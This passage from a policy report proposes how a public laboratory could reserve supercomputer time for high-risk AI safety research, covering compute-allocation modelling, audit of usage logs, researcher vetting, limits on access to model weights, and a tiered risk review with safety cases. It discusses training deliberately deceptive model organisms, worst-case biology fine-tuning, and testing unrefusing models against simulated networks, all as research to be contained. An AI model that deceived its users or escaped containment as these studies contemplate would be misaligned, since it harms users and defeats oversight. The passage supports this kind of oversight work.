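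Each use of computing has diminishing returns. The speed of capability research is proportional to the square root of its computing, so halving its share slows it by 29 percent at any given moment. Because the company keeps adding chips, this delays its completion by only 4.1 months. The value of customer services also depends on the square root of computing. Half of safety learning happens without dedicated computing, so doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

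Gan's main result is that the best source of extra computing for safety research depends on what happens to the capability researchers' chips at the end of the period. If customers could use all of them immediately, the customers' share of computing in the main case would jump from 35 to 95 percent, and the value of their services would rise by 64 percent (the square root of 0.95/0.352, minus 1). Delaying that gain would lose a lot of value, so it is better to take the extra safety computing from customers now. If customers could never use more than their original 45 percent, the gain would be only 13 percent. Delay would then lose little, and capability researchers should give up computing too. The dividing line is a gain of 34 percent, reached when customers get 63.5 percent of the chips at the end.

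When customers pay at a constant rate, the safety share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. Using more of the safety computing early lowers that chance to 51 percent, because knowledge gained early reduces all the later risk. Gan took the 75 percent from an example by the AI Futures Project rather than forecasting it from data. In a version that starts at 25 percent, using more of the safety computing early reduces the risk to 14 percent.

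The dividing line depends heavily on the inputs. If more than 64 percent of a company's computing goes to research, capability research is the cheaper source no matter how many chips customers can use. Anthropic's securities filing implies that at least 73 percent of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 was for something other than paying customers. Gan concludes from those accounts that extra safety computing should come from capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users and the company's internal use, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

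The model also assumes that the regulator can see how the company uses its chips, that the company obeys the rule, and that total computing grows on schedule regardless of the rule. It covers one company and represents its rivals only through the 12-month limit. In the main case, the danger ends at the end of the period.

Only part of this applies to a public laboratory. It has no paying customers, and a reserved share would mostly take time from climate scientists, physicists and other researchers. Finishing their projects sooner would not free a large stock of chips for anyone, so the central comparison in Gan's model has no real equivalent. Slowing those projects would not reduce the risk from AI either, whereas slowing a company's capability research gives safety researchers more time. A public machine also usually stays about the same size for years, while the company's computing in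 the model doubles every six months.

The value of science may also show diminishing returns to computing. If it were proportional to the square root of computing time, a 5 percent reservation would reduce the value of other users' work by 2.5 percent, and a one-third reservation would reduce it by 18 percent. These figures probably understate the loss on an oversubscribed machine. INCITE turns away many proposals that its reviewers consider worthy, so the last project to win time may be nearly as good as the average one. Losing 5 percent of the hours could then reduce the value by close to 5 percent.

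Gan's case for spending early seems to conflict with the AI Futures Project's plan to start at 5 percent and increase the share later. The two differ mainly because Gan assumes that enforcement works from the first day, while the AI Futures Project wants to limit the damage if it doesn't. A laboratory that has never reviewed high-risk AI research can't assume that enforcement will work from the first day, so it should probably start with a small share.

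### Checking that the hours went to the stated purpose

A public laboratory's scheduler already logs who ran each job, on how many GPUs and for how long. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies also log the type of work, the model and the data. A laboratory could require the same details for every job that uses reserved hours and compare them with the approved plan. If a team had permission to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model for 1,000 GPU-hours, a job with a model 50 times larger would stand out.

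Users write most of these labels, so someone has to check them. Staff could choose GPU-hours at random from the log, then read the code and results of the jobs behind them. If they checked 60 and found no misuse, they could be about 95 percent confident that less than 5 percent of the hours had gone to something else. This works only if the staff understand the research well enough to recognise misuse. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems so they can monitor figures such as its computing allocation.

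Dean and Larsen think companies could too easily cheat a basic log, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. That may be accurate enough to limit a use that takes up two thirds of a company's computing. But an error of 6 percent of the whole machine would be larger than a 5 percent share, so a public laboratory should measure errors against the reserved hours alone.

University researchers have less reason to cheat than a company under a legal limit. A more likely problem is that applicants will describe ordinary AI projects as high-risk if the reserved share is easier to win than normal time. The laboratory has an incentive to accept these projects, because a fully used quota looks like a success. When it receives too few good proposals, it should report that and release the spare hours openly for that year.

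### When safety work also makes models more capable

The hardest projects to classify are those that both study a danger and improve a model. When work served safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) also prefer to count doubtful work as capability work, and they treat activities that use little computing as negligible.

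Those rules make sense when the aim is to limit how much computing a company spends on better models, but they would work badly for a reserved share. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss deliberately made the model better at biology, so a strict rule might exclude the kind of project that the share is for. And a model organism may need only a few GPU-hours but still deserve attention.

The AI Futures Project would avoid most of these judgements by making companies publish the code and results of their safety research, with some exceptions. A company that secretly used safety research time to improve its models would then pay for all of the work but share the benefit with its competitors. But publishing high-risk research could help attackers. A laboratory could partly discourage the same misuse without publishing by showing the full results to independent auditors and preventing the team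 from using them in a commercial product.

The AI Futures Project also suggests having auditors estimate how much a company would gain by using the findings in its own best models. A public laboratory could ask for such an estimate before approving a project and again when the project ended. Gan's simulations suggest this would be worth the effort. With a fixed rule and customers able to use all the freed chips, the risk in the worst case was 5.9 percentage points higher than with an informed choice. Knowing in advance whether safety work also advanced capability removed that gap, while knowing whether safety research was unproductive did not reduce it. However, Gan assumes that the classification is free and always correct.

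A workable rule would limit a team's use of the reserved share to the hours it needs to answer its safety question. If the question is whether an AI agent can discover a better training method, the reserved share would cover the runs that test this. A team that wants to keep improving the method after the agent succeeds should have to stop and apply again, this time for hours from an ordinary allocation. If an audit finds that a team carried on without permission, the laboratory could take back the team's remaining hours and deduct the misused ones from its next award.

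## How would outside researchers gain access?

A university team that wins time on a DOE supercomputer may wait another month or two before all its members can log in, mostly because of checks on foreign nationals. DOE uses these checks to prevent spying and breaches of export law. The checks reveal little about whether someone would misuse a dangerous AI model, and the published rules for ordinary projects at Oak Ridge do not stop a team from taking such a model out of the laboratory. A laboratory that opened its machines to high-risk AI research would also have to decide how much access each team gets to a model and what the team may take out.

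### From application to first run

Suppose a professor, a graduate student and a postdoctoral researcher at an American university want to train an open-weight model to deceive its users and then study how it does so. The professor and the student are US citizens, and the postdoc is an Indian citizen. They need 250 node-hours on Frontier. The director of Oak Ridge's computing centre can award that much time at any point in the year.

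The professor applies as principal investigator (PI), the person responsible for the project. Nationality rules out very few applicants at this stage, though under OLCF's *Principal Investigator's Agreement* the centre refuses those from Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. By signing the agreement, the professor promises to keep all work within the approved project and to report any change in its scope. If the team later decided to train its model to write malicious software as well, the professor would have to tell the centre first.

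After the scientific review, the laboratory's export control staff check whether the project will use or produce sensitive or proprietary data, according to OLCF's *New to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility*. If it will, the security team arranges a call with the professor. The university also needs a user agreement with UT-Battelle, the company that runs Oak Ridge for DOE, though a large research university probably has one already. The laboratory needs at least 15 days to process the professor through its personnel system.

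The centre then creates the project, and all three people apply for accounts. The professor approves each application. The professor also needs an account, because leading a project does not provide one. Users prove their identity and receive a small device that generates login codes. They also agree to complete any training the facility assigns, though OLCF's policies mention none on the hazards of AI.

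The student can now start work, but the postdoc has to submit another access request, which takes 15 to 35 days to approve. If nothing goes wrong, the whole team could therefore be running jobs 30 to 50 days after the project wins computing time.

That estimate may be too low, because OLCF's figures date from when Oak Ridge still ran its older Summit machine, and DOE has since tightened its rules. The current ones are in the Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), an order that covers remote access as well as visits. For many foreign nationals, DOE must complete an "indices check" before access begins. This means asking other government agencies whether they hold information about the person. Published waiting times vary widely:

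| Place | People from countries on DOE's sensitive list | Other foreign nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge computing centre | 15 to 35 days | 15 to 35 days |
| Berkeley Lab | 60 days | About 21 days |
| Fermilab | 60 days, or 45 for some renewals | 1 to 5 days |
| NERSC | Usually under a week | Usually under a week |

The figures from Berkeley Lab and from Fermilab's *Foreign National Access Program (FNAP) Office Review Timelines* (2026) are mainly for staff and visitors. NERSC's *Account Policies* cover people who only use its computers, usually remotely. NERSC is part of Berkeley Lab, so the same institution can admit remote users quickly even if it is slow to admit visitors.

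India is on the sensitive list, along with Israel, South Korea, Taiwan and others. But DOE lets people from most of these countries start before the indices check is complete if they do research under a user agreement at one of its civilian user facilities, which include Oak Ridge's computing centre. The Indian postdoc might therefore still start within 35 days.

The postdoc could lose this exception if the team changed its topic. DOE treats some unclassified subjects as sensitive, including export-controlled technology and protected information about weaknesses in computer systems. A project that tests whether a model can find new software flaws might well count as sensitive. Jefferson Lab (2025) told its staff that the longer vetting applies to any foreign national whose work involves sensitive subjects. At a site that does classified work, even a Canadian colleague on such a project would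 have to wait for this vetting.

A Chinese postdoc would face stricter rules, because DOE counts China as a "country of risk". The check would always come first, and the postdoc would also have to list up to ten years of work history, all publications and their co-authors, any money received from the government of a country of risk in the past seven years, and any immediate relatives who work for such a government. A user facility would require little more than this. Elsewhere in DOE, a project in a restricted field of technology would also need an under secretary's approval and a written explanation of how the access benefits the United States. If a laboratory built a separate machine for high-risk AI research, its decision whether to run the machine as a user facility would therefore affect who could use it. The three weapons laboratories may not admit Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North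 Korean citizens without a waiver that DOE certifies to Congress.

These rules do not apply to US citizens. The graduate student would have to prove their identity, but OLCF's published steps do not include a background check.

Taking results out is much easier than gaining access. The team copies its files through dedicated transfer computers and has 30 days after the project ends to collect what remains. OLCF deletes leftover data after 90 days. Users are responsible for obeying export law, but for ordinary projects OLCF describes no inspection of what they take. The deceptive model's weights would leave the same way as the output of a climate simulation. That is acceptable for a small model organism but would be reckless for a strong model trained to help with pathogens, especially because OLCF's users promise to make their best efforts to publish their results.

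### How much of the model does a team need?

A laboratory can reduce this danger by giving researchers only as much access to a model as their experiment requires.

The most limited access is an interface through which researchers send a model questions and read its answers. Oak Ridge already runs such a service for a few open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b, according to OLCF. This is enough for most capability tests and for studies like AISI's sabotage scenarios, in which testers only observe what a model does. But if the host leaves the safeguards on, testers may not be able to tell whether the model lacks an ability or is refusing to use it. The host could solve this by offering a version without refusals, as developers often do for CAISI. Researchers can't use a question interface to change the model or see how it arrives at an answer.

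Some hosts also offer fine-tuning through an interface. The team uploads training examples, the host trains the model, and the team questions the new version without holding its weights. A group could make a small sycophantic model this way, but a host that screens out harmful training data would block many model organisms. Researchers probably could not run OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss either, because a simple fine-tuning service does not support that kind of reward-based training with web search. They also could not find out whether several misaligned models share an internal mechanism, because the interface shows only the models' answers.

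For those projects, the host can run the researchers' own programs where the weights are held and release only results that its staff have approved. The team studying deception could record the model's internal signals when it lies and when it tells the truth, then compare them. The team could also use any training method. This arrangement suits planned experiments better than exploratory ones. If staff take two days to clear each batch of results, a team that normally adjusts its experiment several times a day will get much less done. Other groups would also find it harder to repeat the work, because they could not take the model to their own laboratory.

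A team with full possession of the weights avoids these obstacles, but it can also leak the weights. Everyone already has this access to an open-weight model, so a laboratory gains nothing by guarding the original, but it should guard the altered weights that the team produces. A sensible rule would let a team bring in any open-weight model, train it as the approved plan requires, and take out only measurements, with a possible exception for a small deceptive model. A company's unreleased model should rarely leave the host, whatever the project.

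### NAIRR Secure and the Genesis Mission

NAIRR Secure, part of the NAIRR pilot, is the closest thing the United States has to a shared computing service for sensitive research. DOE and the National Institutes of Health jointly lead it. According to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, it is intended for research on data that need special protection, and the pilot was meant to assemble examples of secure computers and privacy tools and work out what a permanent service would require.

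Oak Ridge contributed Summit and a security system called Citadel. The laboratory and the Department of Veterans Affairs used Citadel to analyse veterans' health records, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Advancing Safe and Secure AI Research Infrastructure* (2024). Citadel now also works with Frontier, and OLCF's *Citadel User Guide* lists data covered by arms export rules among the kinds Citadel can handle. A presentation by Fuson describes separate login computers and file systems, which users can reach only from approved internet addresses. OLCF checks the nationality of everyone on these projects because citizens of some countries are not allowed to see the data.

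Citadel would suit a high-risk AI project better than an ordinary Frontier account, but its designers built it to protect data such as hospital records. Those records are dangerous only if they get out, and staff know from the start which files to protect. An AI project can create something dangerous while it runs, such as altered weights or a working method of attack, and the model may also act on its own. NAIRR Secure would therefore need to limit what models can do as well as what users can see, and it would need staff who can recognise a hazardous result.

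The NAIRR pilot lists AI safety among its research areas, so the team studying deception could apply. The pilot requires results to be open and publishable, and expects teams to share everything their projects produce "to the extent possible". A safety team could try to use that phrase to justify withholding a dangerous model, but getting a written exception before the work begins would be better.

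The Genesis Mission's founding order, Executive Order 14363, has stricter language about access. Published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), it requires the Secretary of Energy to set uniform and stringent rules for outside collaborators who use the mission's data, models and computers. These rules must cover cybersecurity, privacy, classified information and export control. The Secretary must also set procedures "to ensure the highest standards of vetting and authorization" for users. The order gives deadlines for several other tasks, such as 90 days to identify available computers, but none for setting the collaborator rules or the vetting procedures.

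In *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) noted that the government still had to decide who could use the platform, how to vet them, and whether to open it to science in general or only to national security work. DOE has since chosen hundreds of projects, so it must be admitting outsiders under some rules. It is unclear whether these rules are specific to the mission or the department's usual ones. DOE's new order on foreign nationals tightened vetting in March 2026, but it implements a 2024 defence law. The Secretary's first annual report on the mission was due to the president by November 24, 2026. The executive order requires the report to cover user engagement and student participation, but not vetting.

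### Three arrangements worth copying

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, runs a computing cluster for outside researchers. According to CAIS, users may work only on projects that its staff have approved in advance as safety research, and anyone who uses the cluster for something else faces suspension. A project leader can add up to four collaborators, or more with permission. There is no limit on GPU-hours. Reviews take place every four months, shortly after the deadlines of major conferences, and teams get access until one of the next two reviews. Teams must report on their research at each review, and staff consider a team's earlier output when it asks for more time.

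The CAIS cluster's access process is simple enough for a public laboratory to adopt for a reserved share of its computing time, and its four-month cycle is much quicker than INCITE's yearly one. But the laboratory would need to change the cluster's definition of safety research, which excludes work that improves a model's general capabilities, even if the improvement makes the model safer. Experiments in automated AI research would therefore be out of scope, and some worst-case fine-tuning might be too. CAIS also admits people mainly on the topic and quality of their work, rather than on how much harm an experiment could do.

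Health researchers have a better model for controlling results. A trusted research environment is a secure system in which approved researchers analyse patient records without downloading them. Many use the Five Safes test, which the UK's Office for National Statistics developed. Staff ask whether the purpose is appropriate (safe projects), whether the researchers are trained and trustworthy (safe people), whether the computer system prevents misuse (safe settings), whether the data reveal more than necessary (safe data), and whether the results could identify anyone (safe outputs).

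Four of the five questions would carry over to AI with little change. "Safe data" could become a rule that teams use the weakest model that can answer their question. Checking outputs would be much harder. Staff at a health data centre often look for small numbers, since a table that shows one patient with a rare disease in a small town may identify that person. A dangerous sentence in a model's answer about virology has no such obvious sign, so a laboratory would need a biologist to read the answer or would have to release only scores.

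Releasing only scores also helps when the two sides can't show each other their material. CAISI has worked with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools, on ways to test AI models without disclosing the data involved. One way is to use a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even its operator cannot read. The government could put in secret test questions, a company could put in its model, and only the score would come out. OpenMined is using the same kind of technology in a project with Indiana University to remove personal details from medical records, according to OpenMined's *Two Years In*.

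Such a system might have helped NNSA and Anthropic build their nuclear classifier. It works best for tests that somebody has already designed. If a model scored unexpectedly high, the testers would want to read its answers to find out why, and one side would then have to disclose something.

### Whom would the rules keep out?

Nationality rules address a real threat of spying. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025), a hearing on DOE's laboratories, shows how seriously Congress takes this threat. A check of government records may catch someone with known links to a foreign intelligence service before that person can copy a model.

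DOE's rules for foreign nationals are a crude way to judge who can be trusted. Green card holders count as foreign nationals. So does a Canadian citizen born in India, whom DOE would treat as coming from a sensitive country. Someone who becomes a US citizen is exempt from the next day, though their relatives and skills haven't changed. An American with a grudge or large debts never goes through the process. For high-risk AI research, a laboratory would learn more by checking everyone's record of handling hazardous work, whatever their citizenship.

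The laboratories could lose many talented researchers, because many graduate students in AI at American universities come from abroad. A 60-day wait would take up half of a four-month CAIS project period. Berkeley Lab warns that its approval does not carry over to other laboratories, so a researcher who needs machines at two sites may need approval twice. These delays hurt junior researchers most, since they tend to have short contracts and cannot put a project aside for months.

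Full security clearances would shut out far more people, since the government normally grants them only to US citizens. A laboratory should require them only for work with classified information, such as testing whether a model can explain how to build a nuclear weapon, and not for experiments that make a model lie.

For unclassified work, a laboratory could apply its strictest nationality rules only to the people with the most control over the system. Idaho National Laboratory does something like this. According to its *High Performance Computing*, the system administrators, who can open any user's files, are US citizens, but approved foreign nationals can generally use the machines. On a machine for high-risk AI research, a foreign postdoc could write experiments and see approved results while cleared staff handled the model weights.

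Laboratories could also start the checks earlier. INCITE's deadline for 2027 was June 15, 2026, more than six months before the computing time becomes available, and the check takes about 60 days. Vetting everyone who reached the final round would waste some effort on people who won no time, but successful teams could start at once. For countries of risk, DOE's order already lets under secretaries approve whole categories of requests together, for example under an agreement between governments, which would be quicker than deciding each case separately.

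CAIS gives people in training programmes and other early-career researchers access to a limited part of its cluster. A public laboratory could adapt this approach by letting newcomers begin with small, weak models and move to more dangerous ones after a year of careful work. The Genesis Mission order calls for fellowships and internships that place students at national laboratories, where they could gain the experience and references they need.

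OLCF can revoke the access of anyone who poses "a security, safety, or operational risk". Every laboratory needs such a power, but officials could abuse it to remove a researcher whose findings embarrassed them or a company that had supplied a model. Refusals made in good faith can also be hard to challenge. OpenMined reports that in the first year of its work with NAIRR, reviewers rejected some proposals without clear recourse, although the process improved in the second year. A laboratory should give written reasons when it refuses or removes a researcher, and allow an appeal to someone who works for neither the laboratory nor the company. If the reasons are secret, a reviewer with a clearance could read them on the researcher's behalf.

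## Who would approve a project, and by what test?

A laboratory that opens its computers to high-risk AI research needs to review each project's scientific merit and its danger separately. INCITE and ALCC publish criteria only for merit. The closest precedent for reviewing danger is US oversight of dangerous biological research, though its rules have changed repeatedly since 2024 and there is little evidence of how much harm they prevent.

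### Good science can still be dangerous

Merit reviewers ask whether a question matters, whether the methods will answer it, and whether the team can do the work. A proposal to measure how far an open-weight model could help someone make a pathogen might score highly on all three without being safe. A high score might even mean the project is more dangerous, because a more skilled team will bring out more of the model's dangerous abilities.

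Merit panels also rank proposals against each other and award time to the best ones until the hours run out. A safety review should judge the danger of each proposal separately, and if every application in one year is too dangerous, the laboratory should refuse them all. Safety reviewers also need different knowledge. A computational physicist can tell whether a program will run well on 1,000 GPUs, but probably not whether a model's answer about virology would save an attacker six months.

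Merit still matters, because a badly designed experiment creates the same risk without producing useful knowledge. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) told funding agencies to assess risk only after merit review, and only for proposals they were considering funding. This saves the risk reviewers' time, but it means the agency already favors a project when its risks are assessed.

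### How the United States reviews dangerous biology

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but President Trump ordered its replacement the day before. It is still useful because it set out in detail how officials could weigh a dangerous experiment's benefits against its risks.

It covered two categories of federally funded research. Category 1 was "dual-use research of concern". A project belonged there if it used a listed pathogen or toxin, was likely to have one of nine outcomes (such as making the pathogen resist treatment), and would yield results that someone could easily misuse to do serious harm. Category 2 was work likely to create or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, meaning one that experiments have made more contagious, more harmful or better at evading immunity, so that it may seriously threaten public health. An outcome counted as likely if experts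 would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", even if they were far from certain.

The lead scientist would make the first assessment and flag the project in the grant application. After merit review, a committee of at least five people chosen by the university would check that assessment, weigh the risks and benefits, and draft a plan to reduce the risks. The funding agency would then decide on Category 1 projects. For Category 2, a panel from the agency's parent department would review the project first. Its members could not report to the head of the office that might pay for the work, and an assistant secretary or an official of similar rank would make the final decision.

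A Category 2 project had to meet seven criteria. The science had to be sound and the work ethically justifiable. The benefits had to justify the risks, and no safer method could work equally well. The team and its institution had to be able to work safely and respond to accidents, and they had to communicate the results responsibly and accept continued oversight.

Trump's order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), was stricter about "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful or more contagious. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the order called for guidance on suspending federal funding for this research in the United States until a new policy was ready, and gave the White House science office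 120 days to write that policy. Two days after the order, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) stopped accepting applications for such research.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) came out on July 20, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for research that seeks or substantially risks any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or recreating an extinct one, if serious harm to society could follow. A project that only might produce such an outcome can go ahead after a single national body of officials and outside experts has checked that it will stay out of the banned category.

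Under the 2026 policy, lead scientists must declare in writing whether their proposal could fall into either group, and their institution must certify the answer. The national body should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or 30 days for emergencies and urgent national security work. It may audit up to a quarter of the "no" declarations each year. Scientists who find that their work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report it, they and their institution can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

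The national body was due by October 18 and the agencies' guidance by November 17, although another passage of the policy allows until January 2027 for the guidance. The 2025 suspension continues until both are in place.

The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research does not ban work done purely on computers unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government considers a concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead convene a group to monitor AI in biology. The policy would apply if a team planned to make a pathogen that a model had designed. A team that only fine-tuned a model to be as dangerous as possible in biology would apparently need no approval under the policy.

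An AI laboratory should copy the 2026 policy's enforcement methods, particularly the audits and the duty to stop and report, but use the 2024 policy's test for approving projects. A ban on making models more dangerous would rule out worst-case studies like OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, whereas the 2024 criteria would let a panel approve such a study if the benefits were large enough and no safer method would do.

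### Does the review catch dangerous work?

There is little evidence on whether review prevents accidents. Nobody can count the accidents that didn't happen because of a review, and the cases that become public tend to be ones where something went wrong.

One of these happened at Boston University in 2022, under earlier rules. Researchers there altered the Covid virus and tested it on mice, and NIH rebuked the university for not seeking the government's permission. The altered virus turned out to be less lethal than the original, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022). The case shows how much depends on the first step, because a panel of experts in Washington never sees a proposal if the scientists don't think their work needs review, or don't want it to.

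If two reports are right, the 2025 suspension may have had the opposite problem, stopping fairly safe projects while missing more dangerous ones. It stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report. Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the projects studied antibodies and had no direct link to a pathogen. Yet Reason (2025) reported signs that NIH was still funding risky work on viruses.

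The audits could eventually provide better evidence. If the national body checked a random quarter of the "no" declarations, each wrongly declared project would have a one in four chance of being checked, and the error rate in that sample would give a fair estimate of the rate in the rest. But the policy sets no minimum for how many declarations the body must audit, so it could check far fewer.

Review also takes time. Under the 2024 policy, a university had up to 90 days after classifying a project to submit its risk plan, and the agency then aimed to finish its review within another 90. A six-month wait might be tolerable for a five-year influenza study, but not for a test of the newest AI model.

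Paperwork is another drawback. COGR, an association of research institutions, said that the 2024 policy vastly expanded the work needing review and placed substantial new burdens on researchers and administrators. That is compatible with the view of the Center for Health Security (2025) at Johns Hopkins that the policy was a strong step towards preventing serious accidents and misuse.

Finally, scientists can avoid review by using private funding. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal policy generally doesn't cover privately funded research, apart from rules on certain listed pathogens and toxins. The 2026 policy requires institutions that receive federal life sciences money to report risky work they do with other funding, but it only encourages everyone else to adopt similar checks.

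### A procedure for AI projects

The procedure below adapts the biology rules to a public computing centre. No laboratory has published a similar procedure for AI, so the last column shows which parts come from existing practice or published proposals and which are only illustrative.

| Step | What would happen | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The lead researcher answers fixed questions about danger and signs the form | Existing practice in biology; illustration for AI |
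| Screening | The computing centre checks the answers and assigns a tier | Centres already check technical readiness and sensitive data; checking for danger is an illustration |
| Risk panel | Technical and security experts review the more dangerous projects | Part of the US biology policy; Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an expert board for a government AI project |
| Tiers | Low-risk projects get a quick check and dangerous ones a full review | The 2024 biology policy had two categories; the AI tiers are an illustration |
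| Conditions | The team agrees to a written plan for reducing risk | Part of the US biology policy; illustration for AI |
| Stopping rules | Work halts when an agreed warning sign appears | Part of the US biology policy; published proposal for AI |
| Fresh approval | The team applies again before it uses a stronger model | CAIS requires approval for each new project; the rule for stronger models is an illustration |

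Four questions on the form would probably identify most dangerous projects. Will the team use a model without its safeguards? Will it train a model to have a harmful skill or trait? Could the model run commands or reach other computers? Could the weights or results give someone help they can't already get from public models?

The form should go to every AI project on the machine, however small, because a laboratory that is giving away its own computing time can reasonably ask four questions. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of compute controls, partly to protect privacy, but that exemption makes more sense for a government that wants to monitor private data centres.

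A project would go into the low tier if a leak would give outsiders nothing new and the model could not affect other systems. The centre's staff could approve it within a week. In the middle tier, two panel members, including a security specialist, would have two weeks to decide. The high tier would cover projects that make a strong model more dangerous or let one attack computers in a setting nobody has inspected. The full panel would have 30 days to decide, the limit for expedited reviews in biology. These checks could run alongside the vetting of the researchers.

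A panel of five to seven people would be large enough. It should include researchers who have tested models for dangerous capabilities, a computer security engineer, a specialist in the relevant hazard (a virologist, for example), and someone with access to classified information about threats.

In biology, the national body only makes recommendations, and the funding agency decides. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes a board with legal power to block training runs. That proposal is for a government effort to build AI as capable as people, which is much more dangerous than most academic research. For high-tier projects, a laboratory could require approval from both the panel and a senior official outside the computing centre. Sastry and colleagues discuss a similar idea, requiring several parties to agree before a risky training run could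 start.

Stopping rules need numbers agreed before training starts, or people will argue about them during the run. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends setting the capability level that a team must report well below the level at which it must pause, so that managers get some warning. The proposal would also let both technical staff and leaders call an emergency pause. This is sensible because a graduate student watching the results overnight may be the first to notice a problem.

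The CAIS cluster stops every computing job after 48 hours unless staff have approved a longer run. The rule probably exists to share the machine fairly, but a laboratory could use it to make someone look at the results before training continues. A study using 500,000 GPU-hours on 272 GPUs would pause about 38 times.

It is harder to define when a project needs fresh approval, because "stronger" could mean several things. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests new reports every quarter, whenever a listed capability appears, and whenever "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) rises by a set amount. Under the frameworks they had in 2025, OpenAI would run new tests at every twofold increase, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. If effective compute rose a hundredfold, OpenAI would run six rounds of tests, Anthropic three and Google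 DeepMind two.

A university team often can't calculate effective compute for someone else's model. A laboratory could more easily require a short form whenever the team changes models, and a new review if the replacement does much better on agreed tests. The review should start automatically, because AISI's failure to revisit an earlier risk judgement shows why a laboratory shouldn't rely on someone remembering to ask.

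### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the UK nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965 and that other industries have since adopted it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

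A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence and an argument for why that evidence is relevant. For example, a team might report that hired hackers failed to break into its system. Their failure supports a claim of security only if they were as skilled as the likely attackers and had enough time. Feakins and colleagues criticise one AI safety case for attaching evidence directly to a claim without an argument connecting the two.

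Some AI safety cases argue that a model is safe because it isn't good enough at hacking to do much harm. That argument would work for a small model organism, but not for a project that is trying to make a model as dangerous as possible, so the team would have to rely on containing the model instead. The example below is a safety case for a project that fine-tunes a model to find its most dangerous capability in biology. Its overall claim is that the work is acceptably safe on one named machine for six months.

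| Claim | Argument | Evidence | What could prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The altered weights will stay on the machine | It has no outside connection, and nobody can remove files alone | Network plans, a break-in test, transfer records | Two insiders work together |
| The published results will not help an attacker | The team releases only overall scores | A biologist's check of the draft paper | The scores reveal where the model is strongest |
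| The team will stop in time | Training pauses every 48 hours, and a set score ends it | A rehearsal with a weaker model | The test misses a dangerous skill |
| Nothing dangerous will remain afterwards | Staff delete the weights and all backups | Deletion records that a second person has checked | Someone forgets a copy |

The last column may be the most useful to the panel, because it shows where to look for mistakes. Only high-tier projects should need a safety case. A page of answers is enough for a student with a small sycophantic model.

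Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise to justify a decision already made. They also argue that AI researchers focus too much on tests just before a model's release. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful choices throughout the design, not simply because the test flights didn't crash. A research team should therefore start its safety case when it designs the experiment and update it until the model's weights are deleted. If the panel first sees the safety case when the team is ready to train, it's too late to suggest a safer design.

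### Three hypothetical projects

Suppose a university team wants to measure how well a new open-weight model can attack a simulated company network when it no longer refuses to help. The form shows that the safeguards are off and the model can run commands. The test needs only a few GPU-hours. Theft is a minor concern because anyone can already download the model. The main danger is that the model might reach a real network.

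The panel could approve this project in the middle tier if the laboratory already had a sealed test network that security staff had inspected. Otherwise it would go to the full panel. Inspecting one network thoroughly and reusing it would be much quicker than judging a new one for every project. The team would have to keep someone on duty who could cut the power, and report any new software flaws to the software's makers. The project would stop if the model sent anything outside the test network. Running on Frontier would also require OLCF's written permission.

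Suppose a team asks for 500,000 GPU-hours to fine-tune an open-weight model and find its most dangerous biological capability. The project belongs in the high tier because the finished model would be more dangerous than the public one. The panel should ask what decision the result would change. The case for the experiment is much stronger before the model's release, because afterwards the main benefit would be a warning to the government and other developers.

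The panel should also ask whether a smaller study would be enough. It could approve 50,000 GPU-hours first and grant the rest only if the early results did not answer the question. Training would end once the model passed an agreed danger level. The team might never learn how dangerous the model could become, but a developer deciding whether to release it may only need to know that it is too dangerous. The team would publish overall scores and delete the weights, much as the 2024 biology policy required institutions to destroy dangerous agents they no longer needed.

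The third team wants to train a 7-billion-parameter model to deceive its users in order to test methods of detecting lies. The project needs 1,000 GPU-hours. The model has no access to other computers, and a leak would do little harm. Staff should put the project in the low tier and approve it within a week, on condition that the team labels the model clearly and never offers it to the public. If the team later wanted to repeat the experiment with a model that can work unsupervised for days, it would have to apply again, probably in the high tier.

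### Would the panel work?

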